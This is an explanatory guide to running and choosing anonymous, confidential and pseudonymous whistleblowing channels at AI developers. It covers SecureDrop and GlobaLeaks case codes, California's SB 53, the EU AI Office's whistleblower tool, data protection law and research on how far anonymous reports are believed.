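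Open code is good evidence about a program but weaker evidence about the machine that runs it. Both GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop publish their security audits, and U4 reports that the 2018 audits found no high-severity problems in either. Those results are now old, and they are of little use in assessing a particular installation on rented cloud servers, where another company may manage the machine. An operator can make a rough check by sending a test report from a known address and asking the vendor and its host, in writing, for everything they hold about it. An empty reply is weaker evidence than an audit, but the request takes little effort, and a reply that includes the address shows that it was recorded.

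### What a one-way channel gives up

The purest anonymous channel is one-way, such as an unsigned letter or a web form that gives the reporter no way to return. Its advantages are that the reporter has no access code to hide and makes no second connection that someone could log.

But the case handler can't ask her anything, and she gets no feedback. After two months of silence, she can't tell whether the company is investigating carefully or hasn't read her report, and she may take the concern outside the company when it was about to be resolved.

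In a one-way channel nobody can warn the reporter, and operators seem least likely to think of this loss. Suppose the case handler needs to request the missing logs, knowing that the request will point to six people. With a two-way channel he could first ask her whether any of them has already complained openly, or whether she wants time to see a lawyer, but without one he has to decide for her. If the vendor later discovers a break-in, or the company starts looking for the source, she will hear of it only if everyone does.

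A good form recovers some of this by including the questions a case handler would ask: which model, which test, where to look and who else could confirm it. The channel's operators can also post general notices to all staff, though the people under investigation will read them too. One-way reporting works best when the report can stand alone, as the evaluator's nearly can. When it can't, a case code lets the handler and the reporter exchange messages.

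### The anonymous channel that California requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires some AI developers to run an anonymous channel. The AGORA archive of AI laws has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The requirement applies to any "large frontier developer", defined as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't always tell which developers qualify. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known example, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

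Such a company must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can disclose information anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

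The evaluator would do better to rely on the second ground. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One skipped test may not show such a risk. But the Act also requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, so if the developer promised the test in that framework, skipping it breaches the Act.

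She is probably covered, because the Act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A contractor doing the same work would not be covered, because late amendments to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a large gap because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

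A company can't send the Act's monthly updates to a reporter it can't reach, so a strictly one-way channel would not comply. In practice the Act requires a pseudonymous channel, but it sets no rules about logs, network addresses or deletion. The quarterly sharing also lets more people see the disclosures, including some who may manage the reporter.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies can probably work out who made an internal report, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel, because fewer people could then have made it. The Act doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try. The Institute also notes that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence, and whom the company then identifies and punishes, may have no claim under that section.

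Companies must notify covered employees of their rights, and a workplace poster is one way to do it. If the poster includes the hotline's web address, people can copy it to their own phones without opening an internal page, which could help keep their visit out of the employer's logs.

### How the companies scored, and what they have published since

*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) is part of a wider rating of AI developers that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published that November. The institute's companion table gives eight companies a score out of 10 for each of 29 features of their whistleblowing arrangements. For anonymous two-way reporting, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each got 10, xAI got 5, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0.

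These scores are based on public documents and on what companies said about themselves. Only OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy at the time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Anthropic said they allow anonymous reports with technical protections and promise confidentiality to reporters who give their names. Google DeepMind claimed only the technical protections. xAI said it allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures, which probably explains its score of 5. The survey question didn't cover whether investigators could write back, so the "two-way" part of the scores must come from other material. Meta is not among the respondents, and its 10 is presumably based on its public documents, which link to a reporting line hosted by the same service as OpenAI's. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, so its 0 may only mean that the raters found nothing.

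A 10 therefore means that a company credibly says it has such a channel. All eight companies scored 0 for a data retention and deletion policy and 0 for independent certification of the system. Both would help an outsider believe a claim of "we delete it" or "we do not collect it".

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies that were still private. AIWI reports that Anthropic commits to internal and external reviews of compliance with the new policy. These reviews could supply the missing audit if they include the vendor's logs, but AIWI had no details of their scope.

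OpenAI replaced its three-page raising concerns policy with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the company doesn't limit the anonymous line to covered employees, which makes the anonymity set larger than SB 53 requires. AIWI also found that the policy commits to an update within 30 days and a follow-up after the case closes, but not explicitly to the monthly updates SB 53 requires. At the end of January, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies.

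## Running a channel that knows the reporter by a pseudonym

A case code lets a case handler ask a reporter questions without anyone at the channel knowing her name. But she has to keep the code secret, and everything she sends under it visibly comes from one person. Most of the work of running such a channel is limiting the harm from these two facts.

GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop both publish detailed accounts of how their codes work. SecureDrop was built for newsrooms, so its documentation calls the reporter a "source", and journalists do the case handler's job.

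### How a case code works

Both systems generate the code at random. A username can reveal who chose it, so SecureDrop (2025) doesn't let sources pick their own. It creates two codenames for each source. The source logs in with one, which is seven words long, and journalists see only the other. Journalists can therefore refer to a source by codename in the newsroom without knowing the one used to log in.

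GlobaLeaks calls its code a receipt. GlobaLeaks' *Application Security* explains that the code has 16 digits so that it looks like a telephone number, which makes it easier for reporters to hide. International telephone numbers have at most 15 digits, so the disguise is more likely to fool someone who glances at the number than someone who searches carefully.

Neither server keeps the code itself. It keeps a hash, the result of a calculation that is easy to run forwards and impractical to reverse. When the reporter comes back and types the code, the server repeats the calculation and compares the results. The code also locks the messages. If the evaluator used GlobaLeaks, the steps in GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* would run like this:

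1. She submits her report. The server gives her a receipt and creates a pair of keys for her, one to lock data and one to unlock it.
2. The server encrypts her unlocking key with a secret derived from the receipt, and stores only the encrypted copy.
3. It creates another key for the report itself, and stores one encrypted copy for her and one for each case handler on the case.
4. Two days later she types in the receipt. The server uses it to recover her key, opens the report and shows her the case handler's question.
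5. She answers, and the server emails the case handler that the report has an update.

Someone who steals the disk therefore gets hashes and encrypted messages, and has to guess codes. There are 10^16 possible receipts, and turning a guess into a key takes about a second, so one computer would need more than 300 million years to try them all. A real attacker would be faster, because GlobaLeaks uses a quicker calculation for the stored login hash and because anyone can rent many computers. Seven random words are harder to guess, since even a list of 1,000 words would allow 10^21 combinations, a hundred thousand times the number of possible receipts.

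A break-in on a running server is more serious. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, the server handles each codename and message in plain text as the reporter uses it, and unencrypted submissions may stay in its memory for up to 24 hours. An attacker who controls the server can wait for the reporter to return and read both the codename and the messages. SecureDrop's developers are working on a new protocol with ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk by one of the developers, also considers what the project can learn from encrypted messengers such as Signal, whose servers can't read the messages they carry.

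GlobaLeaks has an optional "key escrow" that lets administrators restore a case handler's account after a lost password, but also lets them into the account. GlobaLeaks recommends the feature to operators who fear losing reports, and advises against it where only the case handlers should be able to read them. At an AI developer, the administrator may well be someone in the IT department who answers to the people under investigation, so key escrow should normally be left off. Assigning two case handlers to every case is a safer remedy for a forgotten password.

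Operators also need to decide how to notify recipients. GlobaLeaks (2024) emails the recipient about each new report and each update, which leaves a record of when they arrived in a mail system that the employer may own. SecureDrop sends journalists one encrypted email a day saying whether anything has arrived. It also stores only the time of each source's latest message, overwriting the earlier times.

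An AI developer shouldn't copy SecureDrop's rule that newsrooms must keep the server on their own premises. The rule is meant to stop a government from quietly serving an order on an outside host. It works because the newsroom is on the source's side, and SecureDrop's threat model assumes that the host organisation "wants to preserve the anonymity of its sources". If an employer kept the server on its premises, the server would be under the control of the observer the reporter has most reason to fear.

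### When the code is lost, or someone finds it

SecureDrop can't reset a lost codename, because a reset would need an email address or telephone number, and the channel is designed not to hold either. The reporter can only start again with a new codename. She won't see the question the case handler left under the old one, and the case handler can't tell whether she stopped replying because she lost the codename or because she became too afraid to continue.

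If someone writes in under a new code and says she sent the earlier report, the case handler should ask for a detail that only its author would know. Until she gives one, the handler should not reveal anything from the old file or confirm that it exists. A manager who suspects somebody has reported could make the same claim to find out.

SecureDrop encourages sources to write the codename down at first, memorise it, and then destroy the paper. Until then, the codename is better kept on paper in a drawer at home than in the employer's password manager or in a screenshot on a phone that backs up to a work account.

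Someone who finds a SecureDrop codename can log in as the source, send messages and read any replies the source hasn't deleted, but can't see what the source submitted earlier. Someone who finds a GlobaLeaks receipt can read the report itself. On either system, case handlers can limit the damage by writing replies that would mean little to a stranger. For example, they can ask "Do you mean the first suite or the second?" without first restating the allegation.

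The finder can also pretend to be the reporter, and would gain most by saying it was all a misunderstanding and asking the handler to close the case. Where the handler can check the facts without the reporter, as with the evaluator's missing logs, a sudden withdrawal isn't a good enough reason to close the case.

SecureDrop's threat model notes that having a codename proves only that the source visited the site, since a visitor can get one without submitting anything. A court might care about that distinction, but a manager who finds the seven-word codename written down in the evaluator's desk probably won't.

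The code can also help the reporter prove that she made a report. Like the stamped strip that NASA posts back to pilots, it is proof that she alone decides whether to use, for instance by logging in while her lawyer watches. But the code works only for a limited time. GlobaLeaks deletes receipts on a schedule, partly because having fewer live codes makes it harder for an attacker to guess one. A channel should state the expiry date when it issues the code, and set it later than the last date on which it has promised feedback. SecureDrop overwrites the time of each message, so its server is poor evidence of when she first reported. An operator who wants to protect both a reporter's anonymity and her ability to prove when she reported could offer a dated acknowledgement that she can save or decline.

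### From one pseudonym per person to one per transaction

Pfitzmann and Hansen, whose definition of the anonymity set appears in the first section, also sort pseudonyms by how much of a person's activity each one links.

| Kind of pseudonym | What one pseudonym covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Everything the holder does, with anyone | A personal mobile number given on every report |
| Role | Everything the holder does in one role | One "safety evaluator" account used to write to the company, a regulator and a newsroom |
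| Relationship | Everything the holder sends to one recipient | One SecureDrop codename kept for years with the same newsroom |
| Role-relationship | What the holder sends to one recipient in one role | Separate codes for writing to the company as an evaluator and as a shareholder |
| Transaction | One transaction | A new GlobaLeaks receipt for each report |

In their scheme, anonymity is generally stronger the fewer of a person's actions a pseudonym links, so it is weakest with a person pseudonym and strongest with a transaction pseudonym. It depends more on how the reporter uses the software than on the software itself. A SecureDrop source can keep submissions separate by taking a new codename for each one. A GlobaLeaks reporter who adds a second, unrelated concern to an old report links the two.

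Even a fresh receipt links all the messages within one case. The evaluator's first message may fit six people. If the handler asks how she came across the page and she replies that she was covering for a colleague on leave, the two messages together may fit only one. The handler could have asked instead where to find the missing logs, which would have advanced the inquiry and revealed much less about her.

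### What three linked reports give away

Suppose a company has 200 staff, and one of them makes three reports over a year. The first concerns a late security fix that 40 people knew about, the second a misleading chart that 30 people saw, and the third a complaint by contractors that reached 25 people. The reporter belongs to all three groups.

If nothing connects the three reports, an observer has to consider each one separately, and even the most revealing one leaves 25 candidates. If they share a case code, the observer can look for people who fit all three.

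How many there are depends on how the groups overlap. If they are independent, so that knowing about the fix makes someone neither more nor less likely to have seen the chart, the fractions multiply:

200 × (40/200) × (30/200) × (25/200) = 0.75

On average, about 0.75 people besides the reporter fit all three reports (0.69 if the reporter is left out of every count). There is a roughly even chance that nobody else fits, in which case the observer has identified her. Together, the reports have narrowed the candidates from at least 25 to one or two, although no single report was especially revealing.

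In a real company the groups are seldom independent, because people learn things through their teams, and someone who knows one of a team's secrets probably knows the others. Suppose one team of 18 knew about the fix, the chart and the complaint, and that everyone else who knew any of the three was scattered at random among the other 182 staff. The remaining groups have 22, 12 and 7 members, and the expected number who fit all three is 22 × 12 × 7 / 182², or about 0.06. The linked reports then fit the 18 team members and almost certainly nobody else. Linking has narrowed the possible reporters from the 25 who heard of the complaint to 18, but 17 of the reporter's colleagues still fit as well as she does. If all 25 also knew the other two facts, linking would not narrow the group at all.

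Even the independent figure isn't the worst case. Someone who works across departments, such as a programme manager who deals with both security and contractors, may be the only person in the company who could have known all three facts. Reporters like that should take a new code for each concern. One code is usually tolerable for a reporter whose concerns all come from her own team's work, provided she doesn't add details about herself.

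A new code helps only if nothing else connects the reports. The reporter can link them by writing "As I told you in March", and so can a case handler who recognises the writing style and notes "same reporter as the security case" in the file. The handler should keep that suspicion out of anything other people will read.

Separate codes make investigation harder because three reports about the same manager look like three witnesses, even though one person may have written them all. A handler who can't link the reports should not treat them as corroborating each other until independent evidence supports them. It is reasonable to ask a reporter whether she has reported on the subject before, as long as the form explains why the question matters and how answering could harm her.

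### Who could turn the code back into a name

With the codes described so far, no list exists that matches codes to names, so no court can make the operator hand one over.

In other arrangements, the case handler also sees only a code, but somebody else keeps a record linking it to the reporter. An outside ombudsperson might take the evaluator's name, check that she works at the company, and pass on her report as "Reporter 14". Pfitzmann and Hansen call a party in this position an identity broker. The two arrangements look the same to the case handler, but reporters should be told different things about them. With a random code, it may be true that "Nobody can find out who you are from our records". The channel's staff can tell Reporter 14 at most that the ombudsperson has promised not to reveal who she is.

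A third party who holds the key, such as the ombudsperson, can confirm that the reporter had access to the results page, contact her if she loses her code, and warn her if the company starts looking for her. The handler can also learn that three reports came from one person without learning who that person is. For the reporter, though, this is still a confidential channel, because the third party can identify her, and it can fail in the same ways. The operator should tell reporters who holds the key, which country's courts have jurisdiction over the key holder, and when the key will be destroyed.

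### The same report can be personal data in one place and not in another

European data protection law calls data pseudonymised when nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which is kept separately and securely. Reporter 14's file is an example. Lawyers commonly treated such data as personal data no matter who held it, but the EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in September 2025, in a case about a failed Spanish bank.

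The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to the names, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

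The press release on the appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any further analysis of its content or effects.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, even though the sender still can.
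- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it, at the time of collection. The SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The ruling interprets the regulation that binds EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the findings also apply under the GDPR, which binds companies, because the two laws define personal data in essentially the same way.

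The judges' reasoning closely fits a reporting channel, although they weren't considering one. Whether a report is personal data can depend on who holds it. The evaluator's company can compare her coded report with its log of who opened the results page, so for the company the report is very probably personal data about her. A short extract may not be personal data for an outside engineer who receives it without the company's name or access to any log.

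However, the legal test is a poor measure of her safety. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that identification doesn't count as reasonably likely where the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort. But a manager who means to retaliate may ignore a prohibition, and going through a list of six people takes almost no effort. A legal opinion that a file contains no personal data about the reporter therefore doesn't mean she is hard to find.

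For operators, the finding about notice has the most practical effect. If they collect names and send coded reports to outside experts, they should tell reporters about those experts before taking a report. Their duty to the reporter is less certain if they never collect names, but most reports name the people they accuse, so operators can't treat the file as outside data protection law. The simplest policy is to handle every report as personal data and list the possible recipients above the form.

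### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025. The Commission calls reports made through the tool anonymous, but the channel is pseudonymous because reporters return to a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions.

People with a professional connection to a provider can use the Commission's whistleblower tool. The Commission's list, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management bodies. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says contractors can use it too, so it is open to more people than the internal channels that California's SB 53 requires.

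AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the channel's confidentiality policy. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI had some input into the drafting, but says it can't verify the protections in practice.

The consent rule probably has exceptions. AIWI says the AI Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standard that the EU whistleblower directive sets for national authorities. That standard allows some disclosure without consent. Luxembourg's Office des signalements, for instance, may disclose a reporter's identity when this is necessary and proportionate under the law, as in some investigations and court cases. It then tells the reporter in writing, unless that would jeopardise the proceedings. If a reporter uses the inbox without giving a name,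 the AI Office has much less to disclose.

The evaluator would also want to know who hosts the inbox. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, links to Integrity Line, a commercial reporting platform. AIWI says the platform has ISO certification, and Pingen mentions certified encryption. Those are good signs about security in general, but they don't establish what the vendor logs about each visit.

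According to Pingen, the AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days (AIWI says seven days), says within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. If the evaluator reports on a Monday, she should have an acknowledgement by the Wednesday of the following week and know by the Friday of the third week whether the AI Office will take the case. If the model is due for release in ten days, neither date helps much, so she should put the release date in the first line of her report.

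She can also use the deadlines to decide when to log in. Checking the inbox every evening leaves many more traces than checking it on three or four known dates, so it would help if other channels published a timetable too. However, a case handler with an urgent question can't alert her between visits, so she may want to check more often during the first fortnight.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which lists the whistleblower tool among those in use. Under the timetable the Commission announced at the launch, reports of breaches of the Act also came within the directive's protection against retaliation that day. The Commission had warned that, until then, reporters who broke a non-disclosure agreement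 would have no such protection. Some reporters were already covered because the directive also applies to areas such as product safety and information security, as Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) notes.

Advice from before August 2026 that confidentiality is the only safeguard is therefore out of date, but the new protection has limits. An EU directive works through national legislation, so an employee in Dublin or Paris has to rely on Irish or French law and should ask a lawyer how it treats AI Act reports. Staff in the United States can use the tool, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that the AI Office cannot protect them from retaliation. An evaluator in San Francisco still has to rely mainly on hiding her name, along with whatever protection American law offers.

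She should also check that she has opened the right form. The AI Office runs a separate complaints tool, whose web address differs from the whistleblower tool's by one word. Anyone can use it, even without a professional link to the provider, but it doesn't accept anonymous complaints. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* tells complainants to keep a reference number for later messages. This number could easily be mistaken for a case code, but the AI Office already has the complainant's name linked to it.

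## Choosing a channel for a particular report

The right channel depends on whom the reporter most needs to hide from and what she needs from the person who receives her report. A reporter who fears her line manager may be safe giving her name to a compliance officer. That may not be safe if she is accusing the chief executive, because the compliance officer probably ultimately answers to the chief executive.

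The table assumes that each channel works as promised and that the reporter uses her own device. The anonymous channel in the table is one-way, with no case code.

| | Confidential | Anonymous | Pseudonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding from her line manager | Good while the case handler keeps quiet | Good | Good, though each answer may add a clue |
| Hiding from senior leadership | Weak if the case handler answers to them | Good unless they search company records | Same as anonymous, but they may also read her answers |
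| Hiding from the hotline vendor | None if the vendor takes the name | Good if the vendor keeps no logs | Good if the vendor keeps no logs, but she makes more visits |
| Hiding from a court | None until staff delete the name | Good: the channel has only the text and any logs | Fairly good: the channel also has the later messages |
| Hiding from the public | Good unless the file leaks | Very good | Very good |
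| Follow-up questions | Easy | Impossible | Possible if she logs in |
| Being believed | Best | Worst | Close to confidential if she answers questions |
| Feedback | Direct | General notices at most | Through the case code |
| Proof that she reported | Strong if she gets a dated receipt | Weak | Good while the code works |
| Proof that her employer knew | Partial: the case handler knew, but her manager may not have | None | None unless she comes forward |

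The first five rows cover only what the channel itself gives away, not what someone can guess from the content of the report.

### Whether the recipient believes her

In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, Hunton and Rose (2011) gave 83 experienced audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, a case in which someone accused senior executives of falsifying financial reports. Some read that the accusation came through an anonymous channel, and others that it came through a non-anonymous one. The directors thought the anonymous accusation less credible and put fewer resources into investigating it. They did the same with accusations that threatened their own reputations.

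People who investigate for a living may behave differently. In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) adapted the same case for 47 heads of internal audit and 47 of their deputies. These auditors also found the anonymous report less credible, but they set aside about as much money to investigate it as for a non-anonymous one. Their comments suggest they deliberately ignored their doubts. However, Guthrie points out that they may depend on the audit committee for the money.

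A larger experiment, reported in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015), also tested what happens when the reporter can reply. Its 301 participants, mostly compliance and accounting professionals, each read an exchange between an investigator and an accountant who said the chief executive wanted to backdate about $2 million of sales. They rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100 and decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend on it. Anonymous reports scored 72 on average and named ones 79. (The dissertation puts the gap at 32 points, but that is the sum of the gaps between five pairs of groups.) Participants allotted about $60,000 to each kind.

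What an anonymous reporter did next could raise or lower her score by more than those seven points. The lowest score, 65, went to an anonymous reporter who gave half the facts and then ignored a request for more. A named reporter who did the same scored 81. But when the reporter gave all the facts at the start and answered the request by saying she had nothing to add, the anonymous version scored 78.5 and the named version 77.5. Each group had only about 30 members, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a reporter loses little by putting everything relevant in the first message and answering every question, even if only to decline.

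*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the credibility gap between anonymous and named reporters was no longer statistically significant once reporter and recipient could write back and forth, but this doesn't prove that the gap had disappeared. In the dissertation, an anonymous reporter who supplied the facts over several messages scored 74 and named reporters who wrote only once scored 79, a difference that is hard to tell from chance in groups so small. A case code probably narrows the gap, but nobody has shown that it closes it.

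All these experiments used accounting fraud, where documents can establish much of what happened. A researcher who reports that a manager pressured her in private is asking the case handler to rely on her word, so withholding her name probably weakens her report more than it would in a fraud case.

### How many anonymous reports hold up

The largest recent dataset comes from NAVEX, a hotline vendor with an interest in showing that hotlines work. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, investigators fully or partly confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones.

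These rates leave out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. This probably makes anonymous reports look better than they should, because investigators can't question an anonymous reporter who never comes back. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever returned to their report.

Part of the gap comes from what people choose to report anonymously. People withheld their names in 8% of data privacy reports and 40% of discrimination reports. Investigators confirmed 74% of all data privacy reports and 32% of all discrimination reports. Discrimination is often harder to establish, whether or not the reporter gives a name.

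NAVEX doesn't compare named and anonymous reports within each type, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of report types affects confirmation rates. If investigators confirmed named and anonymous reports at the same rate within each of NAVEX's 24 types, the difference in subject matter alone would produce overall rates of about 54% for named reports and 49% for anonymous ones. The actual gap is 16 points, compared with 5 in this estimate. The comparison is loose because the actual gap is between two medians across organisations, while the estimate pools all reports. About half of all reports also fall into two catch-all types, which could hide further differences.

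Anonymity may not be the cause of the remaining gap. People with weaker evidence may be more inclined to hide their names. Investigators may also try less hard, as the directors in Hunton and Rose's study did, or have no one to ask follow-up questions. Other factors seem to matter too. In one comparison from NAVEX's data, people withhold their names more often on web forms than on telephone hotlines (71% against 50%), yet investigators confirm a larger share of the web reports (39% against 33%).

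For someone deciding how to report, these averages matter less than whether a case handler can check her facts without her.

### Whether people will speak without anonymity

Those who prefer confidential reporting argue that a case handler must know who the reporter is to protect her. If he knows her name, he can question her properly and notice if her bonus suddenly falls. Those who prefer anonymous reporting answer that many people will never give him their name, and that a report that is hard to investigate is better than no report.

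Experimental evidence gives some support to confidential reporting. *Whistleblowing in public accounting* asked 122 auditors how likely they would be to report wrongdoing in three scenarios. They were less willing to report if others would learn their identity, but there was no significant difference between reporting anonymously and reporting to someone who would know their identity and protect it. They were also more willing to report if they trusted the firm to investigate and act.

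This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors risked nothing by believing the promise. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared hypothetical and real decisions among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, and found that people underestimate how much retaliation affects their real decisions. An auditor who is satisfied with a promise of confidentiality in a questionnaire may want more protection when her job is at stake.

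Anonymity may also change how people report rather than whether they report. Guthrie cites a 2007 experiment by Kaplan and Schultz as evidence that adding an anonymous channel may lower people's intention to report through any channel. At the least, an anonymous channel seems to draw some people away from channels where they would give their names. In NAVEX's data, 55% of reports to the median organisation were anonymous, but nobody knows how many of those reporters would have stayed silent without an anonymous option.

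More reports are not always better. In a laboratory experiment described in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of real misconduct, but unfounded claims then gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent. The experiment tested protection in general, so it is only indirect evidence about anonymity.

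The strongest reason for an AI developer to offer anonymity is that its promise of confidentiality may be weak. AIWI found that only the EU appendix of OpenAI's 2026 policy mentions the reporter's consent to sharing her identity. AIWI also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest, not the reporter's. An employee in San Francisco therefore has good reason to withhold her name.

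A developer can offer both a confidential channel and a pseudonymous one. Many reporters will then start with a case code and give their names later, if at all. This answers most of the complaint that investigators can't follow up, but it does much less to help a reporter who suffers retaliation.

### Proving retaliation when nobody knew the name

To win a retaliation claim, an employee generally has to connect her report with what her employer did to her. If the manager who dismissed her didn't know she had reported anything, he can say that the report played no part. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, she has to show that the employer knew or suspected that she had reported. Evidence of suspicion could be a message asking whether she wrote the report or a record that the security team searched for its author.

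A confidential channel only partly solves this. The case handler knows her name, but if he keeps it confidential, her manager doesn't and can deny knowing just as firmly. An open report gives the clearest proof that the manager knew.

European law is more helpful. The EU whistleblower directive protects anonymous reporters who are later identified if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive, and if they used one of the routes it allows. Once such a reporter shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. But she still has to show that the report was hers, which is why a working case code or a dated acknowledgement matters so much. The employer may also argue that it could not have been punishing her for a report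 it didn't know about.

A pseudonymous reporter can reveal her identity later. Her lawyer can write to the company identifying her as the person who made the report under a particular case code, and from that day the company can't claim it didn't know she was the reporter. The letter does little to help her challenge a demotion from the month before. If she decides to send it, the best time is before a pay review or a round of redundancies. She can't take it back, so she should first ask the lawyer which law would protect her.

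Even a reporter whose identity is known may struggle to have a retaliation complaint confirmed. In 2025, NAVEX's clients confirmed only 16% of the retaliation complaints they investigated. These were employers' internal investigations, so the figure doesn't measure how often such complaints succeed in court.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Because nearly all whistleblowers try internal channels first, the figure would be about as high even if internal reporting were no riskier than any other kind. A better reason for caution about internal channels is the Supreme Court's Digital Realty ruling, which AIWI also mentions. It held that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company, because the Act requires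 a report to the US securities regulator.

### When four people know

Suppose a research director tells three colleagues that he won't inform the board about a failed safety test, and one of them wants to report it. The director will have three suspects, whichever channel she uses.

Hiding her name from the channel could leave her in the worst position, where the director suspects her enough to punish her but she can't show that he knew she was the reporter. Her two colleagues may suffer too.

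If a lawyer confirms that the law protects such a report, she should report confidentially to a case handler who doesn't answer to the director, such as a board member or a regulator. She should get a dated receipt and agree with the case handler how he will approach the director. An internal case handler can also ask to review any dismissal or pay cut among the three colleagues, without revealing which of them reported.

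If no law protects her, having her name on file helps her much less. A pseudonymous channel is then the better choice, because it leaves some doubt about who reported and still lets her come forward later. The case handler can also ask every research director for all recent test results, so that the request doesn't point to her.

The evaluator who found the copied figures, with six people able to open the page, is closer to this case than to the next.

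### When 400 people know

Suppose a company has publicly promised to let outside testers finish before it releases a model. It then messages 400 staff to say it will release the model without waiting for the testers. One of the 400 wants to report the broken promise.

She should use a pseudonymous channel from a personal device. The case handler can find the message himself, so her name would add little to her credibility, while a confidential channel would create a file with her name in it. A one-way form would also work, but it would leave her without feedback or proof. If she doesn't want to risk keeping a code, she can destroy it after submitting and be no worse off than with the one-way form.

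The choice depends on her remaining one of 400 possible reporters. She should not quote anything that only her team received or attach a screenshot that shows her account. If the case handler asks how she feels about the decision or what her role is, she can decline to answer and point him to another document. If she was the only person who objected when the message went out, that objection distinguishes her from the other 399.

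### When she has already raised it openly

A researcher tells her manager in a team meeting that the company isn't properly monitoring a model it uses internally. The manager brushes her off. Two weeks later she considers using the anonymous hotline.

Her manager will probably attribute any report on the subject to her, so the hotline would do little to hide her identity from the person she has most reason to fear. Using it would also give up the advantage that her manager knows she raised the concern, although she still lacks a record of having raised it.

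She should therefore report under her own name to someone above her manager or outside the manager's team. The report should say when she first raised the matter, who was there and what the manager answered. If she wants to keep her identity from the rest of the staff, she can use the confidential channel, but she shouldn't rely on it to hide her identity from her manager. Before she writes, a lawyer can tell her whether she also needs to report to a regulator to be protected.

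Her choice would be different if several colleagues had made the same complaint, or if she wanted to report a separate concern that she had never mentioned. Each new concern needs its own choice of channel, and preferably its own case code.

### Asking before reporting

Some people aren't yet sure they have anything to report. A researcher may not know whether a practice that worries her is normal elsewhere, and asking an expert she knows could reveal both her concern and her employer. AIWI, then called OAISIS, started Third Opinion for people in this situation in December 2024. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) describes the service as a way for people at frontier AI companies to get independent experts' opinions.

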